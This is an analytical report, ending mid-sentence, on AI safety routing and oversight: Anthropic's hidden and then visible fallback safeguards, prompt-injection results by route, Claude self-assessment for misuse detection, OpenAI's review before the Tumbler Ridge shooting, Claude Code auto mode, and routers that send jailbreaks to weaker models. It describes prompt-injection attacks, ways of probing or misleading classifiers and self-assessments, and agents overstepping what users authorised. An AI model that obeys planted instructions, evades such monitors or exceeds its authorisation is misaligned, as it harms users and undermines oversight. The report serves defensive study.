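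Anthropic backed down within about a day, apologised and told reporters that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It said it would now send flagged requests about frontier AI development to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as it already did with cyber and biology requests, and would give developers using the API a reason for each refusal.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic also explained why it originally chose a hidden safeguard. According to the company, attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which allowed Anthropic to release the model quickly with very few false positives.

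The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. A notice, like a refusal, shows an attacker that a request was flagged, which helps them reword the next one to fall just outside the classifier's boundary. To prevent this, the classifier must also catch many requests that closely resemble the forbidden ones, including some from innocent people. If attackers can't tell which requests were flagged, the boundary can stay close to the forbidden requests.

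But a rival laboratory could often detect the weakening anyway by running Fable's code and comparing it with code from other models, and the system card had already given it reason to be suspicious. An innocent user would be much less likely to check. Secrecy also makes the claim of "very few false positives" hard to test, since people can't report an intervention they can't see. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests so that it can narrow its visible safeguards, but it couldn't have corrected the hidden one this way.

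ChatGPT's routing in 2025 fell between the two, because users could find out which model was active only by asking. The secrecy did less harm there because OpenAI meant the replacement to give a better answer, while Anthropic meant the hidden safeguard to give a worse one. Subscribers who preferred the original model still had the same difficulty finding out what had happened.

When Anthropic made the frontier development safeguard visible, its spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. Anthropic has since found a way to discourage probing without hiding anything. To disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, it charges for requests about biology, distillation or frontier AI development even if they are blocked before Fable has written any output. An attacker who tries thousands of wordings must pay for every failure. Innocent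 users must also pay when the classifier blocks them by mistake, though Anthropic says that its false positive rates are lowest in these three categories. It doesn't charge for cyber requests that it blocks before any output.

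## Does the replacement model handle the request more safely?

The case for a weaker fallback depends on the assumption that its answers do less harm. This is plausible when the user is the attacker, but an agent that reads files, emails and web pages also faces attacks from other people. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in content the agent will process. For example, an email might contain an instruction to forward a month of internal messages. If the attack works, the agent follows the instruction as though it came from the user.

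If something in the session triggers Fable's cyber classifier, Opus 4.8 takes over and has to resist the hidden instruction, even though the user may have only asked for a summary of an inbox. For the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic tested prompt injection with this fallback switched on for the first time and reported results for the two routes separately. The Fable 5.2 system card, which Mowshowitz reviewed in November 2026, also has a section on prompt injection. The figures below apply only to Fable 5.1, since a new classifier or fallback model could change them considerably.

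### How often did attacks succeed on each route?

On a benchmark run by Gray Swan, attacks succeeded about as often when a run fell back to another model as when Fable handled it directly. The benchmark has 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked against many models. They cover 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, calls tools or operates a computer through its screen. With Fable 5.1, 23% of runs fell back. Attacks succeeded in 1 of those 1,653 runs (0.06%) and in 4 of the 5,471 that Fable handled itself (0.07%). The older Fable 5 fell back in 60% of runs, and attacks succeeded in 1.13% of those and 1.43% of the rest.

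Anthropic concluded that fallbacks do not reduce robustness on this benchmark. For Fable 5.1, that conclusion is based on five successful attacks. One success in 1,653 fallback runs is compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.3%, several times the direct rate. The two routes also handled different mixes of tasks. About half of the coding runs fell back, compared with under 10% of the others, but most successful attacks were in computer use. Fable therefore faced nearly all of the attacks in the category where they were most likely to work, so the fallback model could be less robust even if the overall rates are similar.

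The results were very different when the attacker could adapt. Gray Swan's Shade, an automated attacker that improves through repeated trials, made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against the older version of Shade, the fallback model Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response, and 9.77% of the attacks on it succeeded. None succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. Gray Swan trained the newer version for longer and on more varied attacks. Against that version, about 64% of requests fell back, and every successful attack was on the fallback model, with none in the 2,826 requests that Fable answered.

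The table also includes two smaller tests. In one, Shade attacked agents that operated a computer through its screen, and in the other, Anthropic tested agents that used a web browser. The card doesn't give every figure by route, so the figures marked "about" are calculated from its percentages.

| Test | Share that fell back | Attacks that succeeded on fallback | Attacks that succeeded against Fable 5.1 directly |
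|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 23% | 1 of 1,653 | 4 of 5,471 |
| Coding, older Shade | 95% | 9.77% | 0 of 369 |
| Coding, newer Shade | 64% | about 89% | 0 of 2,826 |
| Computer use, Shade | 10% | 1 of about 280 | 1 of about 2,520 |
| Browser use | 16% | 21 of about 176 | 8 of about 924 |

The browser test involved two fallback models. Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of attempts, after cyber flags, and 20 attacks (about 17%) succeeded against it. Opus 5 took over in 5% of attempts, after biology flags, and at most one attack (about 2%) succeeded against it. The direct attack success rate was about 0.9%.

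In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a commentary on these results, paddo (2026) argues that "the riskiest-looking traffic gets the least robust model". The article's opening summary goes further, stating that every successful attack was against the fallback model. That is true of the two coding tests but not of the other three, in which 13 attacks succeeded against Fable itself. paddo also concedes that frequent fallback is expected in these tests, because the scenarios look like cyberattacks, which the classifier is meant to react to.

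### What does the overall attack rate measure?

Anthropic's headline figure for the older Shade attacker is a 9.26% success rate against Fable 5.1. Few of those attacks met Fable at all. If f is the share of requests that fall back, the overall rate is the average of the two routes' rates, weighted by traffic:

overall rate = f × fallback rate + (1 − f) × direct rate.

With the published figures, this gives 0.95 × 9.77% + 0.05 × 0% = 9.28%. The difference from 9.26% comes from rounding the 95%. For the newer attacker, the overall rate was 56.87% and the direct rate was zero, so the fallback rate must have been about 56.87% / 0.64, or 89%.

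The overall rate can therefore change without a change in either model's robustness. Fable 5 scored 9.70% against the older attacker, slightly worse than Fable 5.1. But 99% of its requests fell back, and 99% of 9.77% is 9.67%, so the larger share of fallbacks could explain the whole difference. The test provides almost no evidence about how well either Fable model resists attacks, so the two headline figures don't show that Fable 5.1 improved.

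The formula also applies if the system refuses flagged requests, as Anthropic's API does by default. If a refusal ends the run, the fallback rate becomes zero, and in both coding tests the overall rate would be zero too. But the older attacker's scenarios would have stopped 95% of the time, interrupting the work of the attack's victim. The fallback lets the victim's task continue but exposes it to any weaknesses in the replacement model.

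Anthropic also uses injection probes, which check the results of tool calls, such as the contents of a file, for prompt injection before the model acts on them. The probes reduced the attack success rate by just over three quarters against both versions of the Shade attacker, from 9.26% to 2.05% for the older one and from 56.87% to 12.80% for the newer one. No attack had succeeded against Fable directly, so the improvement must have come from the fallback route.

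The probes help less against an attacker who can keep trying. The newer Shade attacker succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios without the probes and in 36 with them. Anthropic regards this test as much harsher than real conditions, because Shade trained on the same scenarios and got 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know the target's setup, and repeated failures make detection more likely.

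### Is Opus 4.8 really less robust than Fable?

A fallback rate of 89% and a direct rate of zero look like overwhelming evidence against Opus 4.8. But the classifier chose which attempts each model received, and it did not choose at random. For the newer Shade attacker, the results fill only two of the four cells needed to compare the models:

| | Success against Opus 4.8 | Success against Fable 5.1 |
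|---|---|---|
| Attempts that the classifier flagged | about 89% | Unknown |
| Attempts that it did not flag | Unknown | 0% |

The gap between the known cells is the sum of two differences:

- the success rate against Opus on flagged attempts, minus the rate against Fable on those same attempts;
- the success rate against Fable on flagged attempts, minus its rate on unflagged ones.

Only the first is a difference between the models, while the second is a selection effect that could be large. If an agent never opens the file that contains the hidden instruction, the attack can't succeed, and the text that might have triggered the classifier never appears. The attempt would stay with Fable and count as an attack it resisted.

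The handover could also distort the comparison. Fable might start following a hidden instruction and write code that triggers the classifier, after which Opus takes over and finishes carrying out the instruction. The successful attack would then count against Opus, although Fable had already failed. A model that takes over mid-task may also be more likely to continue following such an instruction than to start following it.

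For the older attacker, Shade, selection could explain the entire gap. Shade made 200 attempts per scenario, so all 369 of Fable's direct answers could have come from two of the 40 scenarios. In nine scenarios, Shade never succeeded on either route. If most of Fable's direct answers came from those nine, its perfect record would show little about its robustness.

The newer attacker's results are harder to dismiss because it failed completely against Opus in only two scenarios, which account for at most 400 attempts. If each request is one attempt, at least 2,426 of Fable's 2,826 direct answers came from scenarios in which the same attacker had succeeded against Opus at least once. In that case, easy scenarios can't explain Fable's record, although weak attempts within hard scenarios still might.

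For the browser test, Anthropic selected environments in which the agent always encountered the hidden instruction, so differences in exposure don't explain why attacks succeeded far more often against Opus 4.8 than against Fable. However, the classifier could have flagged the more potent attacks. Attacks also succeeded in only 10 of 110 scenarios, so a few unusual scenarios could have a large effect on the rates.

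The way the attacks were developed also put Opus 4.8 at a disadvantage. Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged against the latest ones. Anthropic developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, the model before Opus 4.8. An attack that exploits a weakness in Opus 4.7 is more likely to work on Opus 4.8 than on Fable 5.1. Attacks developed as much against Fable 5.1 might succeed against it far more often.

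Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 comes closer to comparing the models themselves, since its tests did not include fallbacks. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing that card, reports that on one coding test an adaptive attacker succeeded in 0.41% of attempts against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, about five times as often. Across its agentic safety tests as a whole, however, Anthropic described Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5, as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8.

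Opus 4.8 is therefore probably easier to mislead than Fable 5.1 in coding and browser tasks, but the two models could differ far less than the two routes do.

### A weaker model can be more robust

Sonnet 5, a smaller Claude model, resisted the older Shade attacker best, so capability does not explain the gap. The attack success rate against it was 0.3% with extended thinking and 0.15% without. None of its requests fell back to another model, so these rates measure Sonnet 5 alone. The rate for Opus 5 with thinking was 2.68%, although 57% of its requests went to Opus 4.8.

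Sonnet 5 does better than Fable in the headline figures partly because it has no fallback. Fable 5.1 answered few requests directly, and no attack succeeded in those answers. Comparing Sonnet 5 with Opus 4.8 is more useful for choosing a replacement. On the same 40 scenarios, the older attacker's success rate was about 30 times as high on the requests Opus 4.8 received as it was against Sonnet 5 with thinking.

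A newer fallback model would not necessarily solve the problem either. The newer Shade attacker had an overall success rate of 90.93% against Opus 5 with thinking and 86.87% against Fable 5, and in both cases some of the successful attacks were on the model itself. Sonnet 5 again did best, at 19.47% with thinking, but the attacker's success rate rose to 40.30% without it. An operator choosing a fallback has to test its resistance to injection separately from its ability to help with dangerous work, because a model's rank on one is a poor guide to its rank on the other.

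### What test would settle the question?

A paired test could fill in the missing cells. Anthropic could run every attack against both Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8, with the same task and hidden text. The cyber classifier would record its decisions without acting on them, so both models would receive the flagged and unflagged attempts. If the newer Shade attacker also succeeded against Fable in about 89% of flagged attempts, the gap would come from which attempts the classifier flags. If the attacker almost never succeeded against Fable in those attempts, the gap would come from the difference between the models.

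Only pairs in which exactly one model fails help show which model is more robust. If the models were equally robust, each would fail in about half of these pairs. The analysis would need to group attempts by scenario, since 200 attempts at one scenario resemble one another and provide much less evidence than 200 unrelated attacks. Each pair should also be run several times, because an agent can take a different path through the same task.

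Gray Swan could remove the attacker's advantage against older models by training one copy of Shade against Fable and another against Opus 4.8, with equal budgets, and running both copies against both models. A third condition, in which Opus takes over from Fable partway through, would show whether the handover makes an attack more likely to succeed.

Anthropic is better placed than anyone else to test whether the replacement model handles flagged requests more safely than Fable would. It now requires outside evaluators to keep the blocking classifiers on, which makes their results closer to what users experience but prevents them from seeing how Fable would have handled the flagged attempts.

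### Does the fallback behave worse in other ways?

Anthropic also ran its automated behavioural audit with the fallback switched on. In this audit, an investigator language model follows a written instruction to create a situation in which the tested model might misbehave, and examines how that model behaves. A grader then scores each kind of bad behaviour on a scale up to 10. Across about 720 investigations per model, Fable 5.1 scored slightly worse on several measures when it could fall back.

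The replacement models "answer some requests that Mythos 5.1 by itself would have refused", according to an explanation from Anthropic quoted by paddo. The classifier acts on what a request appears to be about, whether or not Fable would have refused it.

However, the audit doesn't isolate the effect of the fallback. Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, which ran without cyber classifiers and stopped when one of its other classifiers blocked a request. So the two setups differed both in what they flagged and in what happened after a flag. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on forbidden cyberattacks, which Anthropic attributes to the missing classifiers. The other losses probably come mainly from Opus 4.8, because Opus 5 scored slightly better than Mythos 5.1 on overall misaligned behaviour in the main audit.

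Anthropic replies that the less aligned model is also "less capable of uplift", meaning that its help adds less to what an attacker could already do. The company argues that at scores this low, the measures of misuse mostly reflect a willingness to give slight help, not how much damage that help could do.

This is a reasonable defence, but it depends on how often each model refuses. The expected harm from a malicious request is

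(1 − refusal rate) × harm done by an answer.

In a test of 61 malicious coding prompts without extra safeguards, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time and Opus 5 refused 83.6%. Because Opus 5 complied more often (16.4% against 9.7%), replacing Mythos with it would reduce expected harm only if its answers did less than about 59% as much damage as Mythos's. On 112 malicious computer-use tasks, Opus 5 refused more often than Mythos 5.1 (93.75% against 85.71%), so it would be safer even if its answers were just as harmful. Neither comparison includes Opus 4.8, the model that receives Fable's cyber requests.

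Anthropic's reply is much weaker for prompt injection, because the attacker needs the agent's access more than its expertise. Forwarding someone's private messages takes little skill, and Opus 4.8 can do it as well as Fable can. Checks that cover both routes protect better here. In the browser test, Anthropic combined the injection probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 110 scenarios. With the same protection, one attack succeeded against Fable 5, after the session had fallen back to Opus 4.8.

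## Which conversations and actions reach a human reviewer?

Some cases need a person's judgment, such as whether a violent message is a threat or part of a story. But people can read only a tiny share of an AI service's traffic, so a router has to choose what they see. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a model screened those exchanges and flagged 1,197 transcripts. Staff read 62, plus 30 chosen at random.

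The order of the review queue matters as much as the flag. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a classifier flags 78% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. The queue then holds 10,770 conversations, of which 780 are harmful. At five minutes each, reading them all would take about 112 people working eight-hour days. A team of ten would read 960 and leave 9,810. If a harmful conversation ranks too low, nobody will read it, even though the classifier flagged it.

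### How does Claude rate its own conversations?

The 78% and 1% in this example are Anthropic's figures for self-assessment, a method that the company has used since June 2026 and made public in October. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how the model that held a conversation also rates it:

1. Claude replies to the user as usual.
2. The system adds a short instruction that asks Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation.
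3. Claude writes a compact assessment. It covers whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved, whether Claude refused, and how high a priority the conversation should have for human review. One sentence gives the reason.

The user never sees this exchange, and Claude doesn't read it on the next turn, according to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of the method.

Self-assessment takes little computation because Claude has just processed the whole conversation. While a language model writes a reply, it keeps the intermediate results for every earlier token in a store called the KV cache. Claude can reuse this cache, so it only has to read a short instruction and write a few tokens. A separate guard model would have to process the conversation from the beginning, along with its own instructions. Some separate safety models use nearly a quarter of a system's computing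 power, according to 凤凰网, while self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computation. Anthropic can therefore assess every response instead of first screening them with a lighter check, which would have limited recall.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false positive rate. These figures measure agreement with another model, so they leave out harm both models miss. The 94% matters more to a small review team, which will rarely get far beyond the high-priority cases.

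The training also relied on a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. 凤凰网 reports that this model studied the full safety rules and wrote example assessments, which Claude learned to imitate. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) then scored Claude's assessments on their format, on whether they identified the violation, its category and any refusal, and on how close their priority score was to the stronger model's. Claude can therefore miss the same problems that the stronger model misses.

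Recall at a 1% false positive rate rose with model size, from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest. When the researchers removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, recall on the missing category hardly fell. A model that had only memorised the listed violations would have done badly on this test, so the result suggests that self-assessment can find kinds of misuse the model wasn't trained to look for.

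### What did self-assessment find?

Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods didn't identify. In the largest case 凤凰网 describes, it found more than 100,000 serious child-abuse violations by a single API customer, and Anthropic reported them to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September 2026, it led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code to write scripts for romance scams. It has also recorded attempts to extract Claude's reasoning for distillation, and cases in which Claude took actions the user hadn't authorised.

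Anthropic finds such cases by looking at organisations as well as single conversations. Each day it groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-priority flags to its safety team. Suppose an organisation has 100 harmless conversations a day, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag. It would collect five or more flags on only about one day in 300. An organisation that misused Claude in half of its 100 daily conversations would collect about 39 flags a day. Grouping works less well when false flags have a common cause, as they might for a publisher of crime novels. A very large customer will also collect many flags by chance.

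Anthropic can't review customer conversations that it doesn't keep. In November 2026, it opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes this as a way for customers whose conversations Anthropic doesn't keep to spot misuse spread over many requests while the data stays in their own cloud. With this system, the first person to look at a flag may work for the customer rather than Anthropic.

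Self-assessment comes too late to stop the reply it assesses, so the user already has any harmful answer by the time anyone reads about it. Anthropic tested self-assessment as a real-time block, but attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, according to 凤凰网. Attackers can also learn from a block, as they can from Fable's visible safeguards. With a hidden assessment, they have nothing to learn from and may keep using the same account while the flags accumulate.

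### Can a model judge a conversation that misled it?

A jailbreak that gets Claude to help could also lead it to judge the conversation harmless. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, calls this a circular dependency, because self-assessment relies on Claude escaping the attacker's framing when it reviews the exchange afterwards. A small external guard model is less able to interpret the conversation, but O'Shei argues that it is isolated from the prompt that misled the main model.

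An external guard model is only partly isolated from the attack, since it usually reads the same deceptive text, but it has different weights and hasn't just written a reply that accepts the attacker's story. Anthropic's success in finding misuse shows that Claude often recognises harm in conversations it took part in, but not how often a jailbreak misled both the reply and the assessment. Now that the method is public, an attacker could also plant text to mislead the assessment, such as a claim that the whole conversation is an authorised test.

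A model that deliberately deceives its users would be a harder case, because if it can hide its aims in a reply, it can also hide them in its self-assessment. O'Shei expects operators to keep both self-assessment, for subtle misuse over many turns, and fixed controls that the model can't influence. Anthropic already uses self-assessment as one layer among several.

### How does OpenAI choose conversations for review?

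OpenAI also uses automated systems to select conversations for human review. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), when the company detected users planning to harm others, it sent their conversations to a small team that could ban accounts. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI might refer the case to the police. At the time, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

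OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) gives a fuller account. Automated tools, including classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching (which compares files with known harmful ones), flag activity. Trained reviewers then look at it alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's past behaviour. They can dismiss the case, act on a violation or pass it on for closer review. Only a limited subset gets an in-depth investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

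A dangerous conversation can still be dropped at several points after an automated system flags it. Better detection would not help when reviewers see a case and decide not to escalate it.

### What happened before the Tumbler Ridge shooting?

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old shot dead eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

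O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers then examined it. They had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

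After the user described scenarios of gun violence over several days, about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed alerting Canadian police, but management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. In a lawsuit filed in September 2026, British Columbia alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. OpenAI contacted the police only after the shooting, as the force confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

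OpenAI's automated system for detecting people who open new accounts after a ban later missed the shooter's second account, which the company found only after her name became public. O'Leary promised to strengthen this detection and to periodically reassess the thresholds that automated systems use for potential violence.

A lower threshold would not have changed the decision of June 2025, since the account had already reached human reviewers. Changing the criteria those reviewers apply matters most in such a case. OpenAI no longer expects a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the same account to the police. The letter gives no estimate of how many other accounts would meet the new criteria, so it is hard to judge how many harmless people OpenAI would report for each real threat.

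OpenAI and Altman faced 37 claims by September 2026 (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). In November, OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss the lawsuits and keep the chat records sealed (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). While the records stay sealed, outsiders can't assess whether the reviewers had enough evidence to act.

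### Who approves an agent's actions?

For agents, an operator has to decide which actions need a person's approval before they run. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic worried that people had stopped reading them, so it built auto mode, in which a classifier takes over most of the user's approvals. Each action goes through up to three tiers:

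1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without a classifier. So do actions that narrow rules in the user's settings allow.
2. Changes to files inside the project folder also run without a classifier, because people can review and undo them with version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and the creation of subagents.

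The classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described it, has two stages. The first outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the second reviews the same material using step-by-step reasoning and can reverse the decision.

Anthropic measured the error rates on three sets of actions. One set contained "overeager" actions, in which Claude tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. Another contained exfiltration tests, in which the agent tried to send private data to an outside destination.

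| Test set | Number of actions | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data exfiltration | 1,000 | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 21, but it also caused most of the misses. The first stage missed 6.6% of the overeager actions, and the second wrongly cleared about another 10% of the total. Improving the first stage alone could not fix those errors. The sample had only 52 actions, so the measured miss rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

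In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user had asked Claude to clean up a pull request (a proposed change to the code), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier actions, since a file or web page may contain a hidden instruction. The classifier therefore can't always determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the right job or guessed.

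### When does auto mode involve a person?

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Auto mode prompts the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If Claude Code is running in an automated script with no user present, the process ends instead.

False positives alone will rarely trigger these limits. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session would need about 5,000 harmless actions to accumulate 20 blocks on average. The limits offer less protection against an agent that keeps trying to do the same dangerous thing. If the classifier independently missed 17% of its attempts, at least one of the first three would get through 43% of the time. The true figure should be lower, since the classifier will tend to treat similar attempts the same way. The limits alert the user only to repeated blocks, so the user would get no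 alert about a dangerous action that the classifier allowed.

Later evidence from Anthropic suggests that people usually approve commands without much care, though careful human approval might still be safer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among the usual requests. The testers blocked it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands 937 times (89%). The testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed, so requiring both to approve would have blocked 943. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

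The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the study probably understates how careful a developer would be with a real database. But real users also approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that people pay more attention when they face fewer, larger decisions.

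Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. In a separate test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of these attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

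Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What changes when an agent delegates?

Delegating part of a task from an orchestrating agent to a subagent can weaken a check, even if the subagent has the same classifier. Suppose a user asks Claude to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on a program. The request is vague, so the classifier should block an attempt to delete branches from the shared server. But the orchestrating agent might tell a subagent to delete every branch on the server that is more than 90 days old. In the subagent's session, that instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the deletion would look like what the user had requested.

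Anthropic runs the classifier when the orchestrator hands a task to a subagent, while the user's original words are still available for comparison. The classifier can block the handover. It runs again on the subagent's full history of actions when the subagent finishes, because a hidden instruction in a file could have taken control of the subagent partway through. If the classifier finds a problem then, the system still delivers the results but attaches a warning. The warning may stop the orchestrator from relying on bad results, but it can't undo anything the subagent has already done.

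### What can operators fix in code?

Ordinary code, not the agent, determines which actions go to the classifier. It sorts actions into the three tiers and counts the blocks. Permission rules in the settings apply before the classifier runs, so a careless rule can remove the check altogether. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command line had written their own rules allowing shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost any program. Auto mode sets aside these broad rules and keeps the narrow ones.

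Administrators can fix the default mode for a whole organisation or turn auto mode off. They can also describe which servers and repositories the organisation trusts, and add "hard deny" rules for actions that the classifier must never approve, even if a user asks. These descriptions and rules are less reliable than a setting enforced by code, because the classifier has to recognise when they apply. For example, it could miss a disguised upload despite a rule against uploads.

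A sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools from the network and the rest of the computer, would stop that upload even if the classifier missed it. But someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. An operator can also withhold the password for a live system from the agent, so that a person has to make the final change. Edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, but a team can set its repository to require a second person to review and approve every change to the main version, however safe a model rates it.

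## How do harmful inputs end up on the wrong route?

A harmful input can take the wrong route even when nobody attacks the router, which may have learned to treat dangerous requests as easy ones or may have stopped working. Attackers can also mislead a router by adding text to a request, or split a harmful task into requests that each look innocent.

### Jailbreak attempts sent to the weaker model

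In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) tested what five routers do with harmful requests. Three came from RouteLLM, a project that trained routers on votes from Chatbot Arena. The other two were commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, each choosing between a smaller and a larger model from one company. The final version of the paper appeared in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference.

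The researchers used 50 harmful requests, both in plain form and reworded with known jailbreak methods. For comparison, they used programming exercises so simple that the weak model should answer them as well as the strong one. A good cost-saving router would send nearly all of these exercises to the weak model.

| Router | Simple programming exercises sent to the strong model | Harmful requests sent to the strong model |
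|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, matrix factorisation | 100% | 4% |
| RouteLLM, BERT classifier | 100% | 8% |
| RouteLLM, based on Llama 3 8B | 92% | 48% |
| Bedrock, Meta models | 32% | 69.3% |
| Bedrock, Anthropic models | 30% | 10% |
| Random choice | 57% | 50% |

Two of the RouteLLM routers sent every easy exercise to the expensive model, GPT-4o, and almost every harmful request to the cheap one, Mistral-7B. Mistral complied with all the harmful requests, while GPT-4o refused all the plain ones, meaning those without a jailbreak. If a router sends 96% of plain harmful requests to Mistral, about 96% of them get a harmful answer. Choosing between the models by coin toss would reduce this to about 50%. The choice of model mattered less for the most effective jailbreak method, which worked on GPT-4o 60% of the time.

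The Bedrock figures are harder to interpret because Kassem and colleagues don't report how often the smaller Bedrock models complied with harmful requests. Sending 90% of those requests to Claude 3 Haiku does little damage if Haiku refuses them.

The RouteLLM routers seem to respond more to a request's category than to its difficulty. When Kassem and colleagues changed a few words so that queries resembled another category, an average of 98% changed route. Adjusting the threshold didn't solve the problem. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 cut the share of maths questions sent to the strong model from 100% to 0%, and moved other kinds of question to the weak model too.

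### Why would training on preferences do this?

A router trained on votes about which answer people prefer can learn to send dangerous requests to the weak model. Suppose people vote on 100 pairs of answers to harmful requests, each pair containing one answer from a strong model and one from a weak model. In 60 cases both models refuse, and the voter calls it a tie. In 25 cases the strong model refuses, the weak one complies, and the voter prefers the weak model's answer. The strong model wins the other 15. A router that estimates the strong model's chance of winning will put it at about 15% for similar requests, and will send them to the weak model if its threshold is higher than that.

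In this example, the strong model loses votes because it refuses harmful requests more reliably. Even if no voter rewarded a harmful answer, the router would learn from the ties alone that the strong model is rarely worth its price on these requests.

There is mixed evidence that routers learn from their training data to send harmful requests to the weak model. Kassem and colleagues found that 45 of 48 harmful requests sent to the weak model closely resembled examples in the training data, and suspected that the data had taught the router to send them there. But they also write that the training examples resembling the harmful requests mostly favoured the strong model, which should have had the opposite effect. They estimate that settling the question would require sorting about 100,000 training examples by category.

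*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, repeats the finding that preference-based routers can send jailbreak attempts to less safe models. The finding is based on 50 harmful requests and on models released in 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. The same misrouting could still occur with any router whose training data record only which answer people liked.

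### What happens when the dispatcher stops working?

GPT-5's router was out of service for part of the model's launch day, which made GPT-5 seem much less capable, according to OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman. This was probably because questions that needed the reasoning model went to the fast one. The fast model was also easier to jailbreak, so the fault could have weakened safety as well as quality.

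An operator has to decide in advance what happens to an input when the dispatcher crashes, takes too long or returns no score. A system that fails open lets the input continue without the check, while one that fails closed blocks the input or sends it to the strictest route.

Consider again the service with a million messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier normally escalates 90% of the harmful messages and sends 20,880 messages a day to the guard model. If the classifier fails for 1% of the day, or about 14 minutes, it leaves 10,000 messages without a score, 10 of them harmful:

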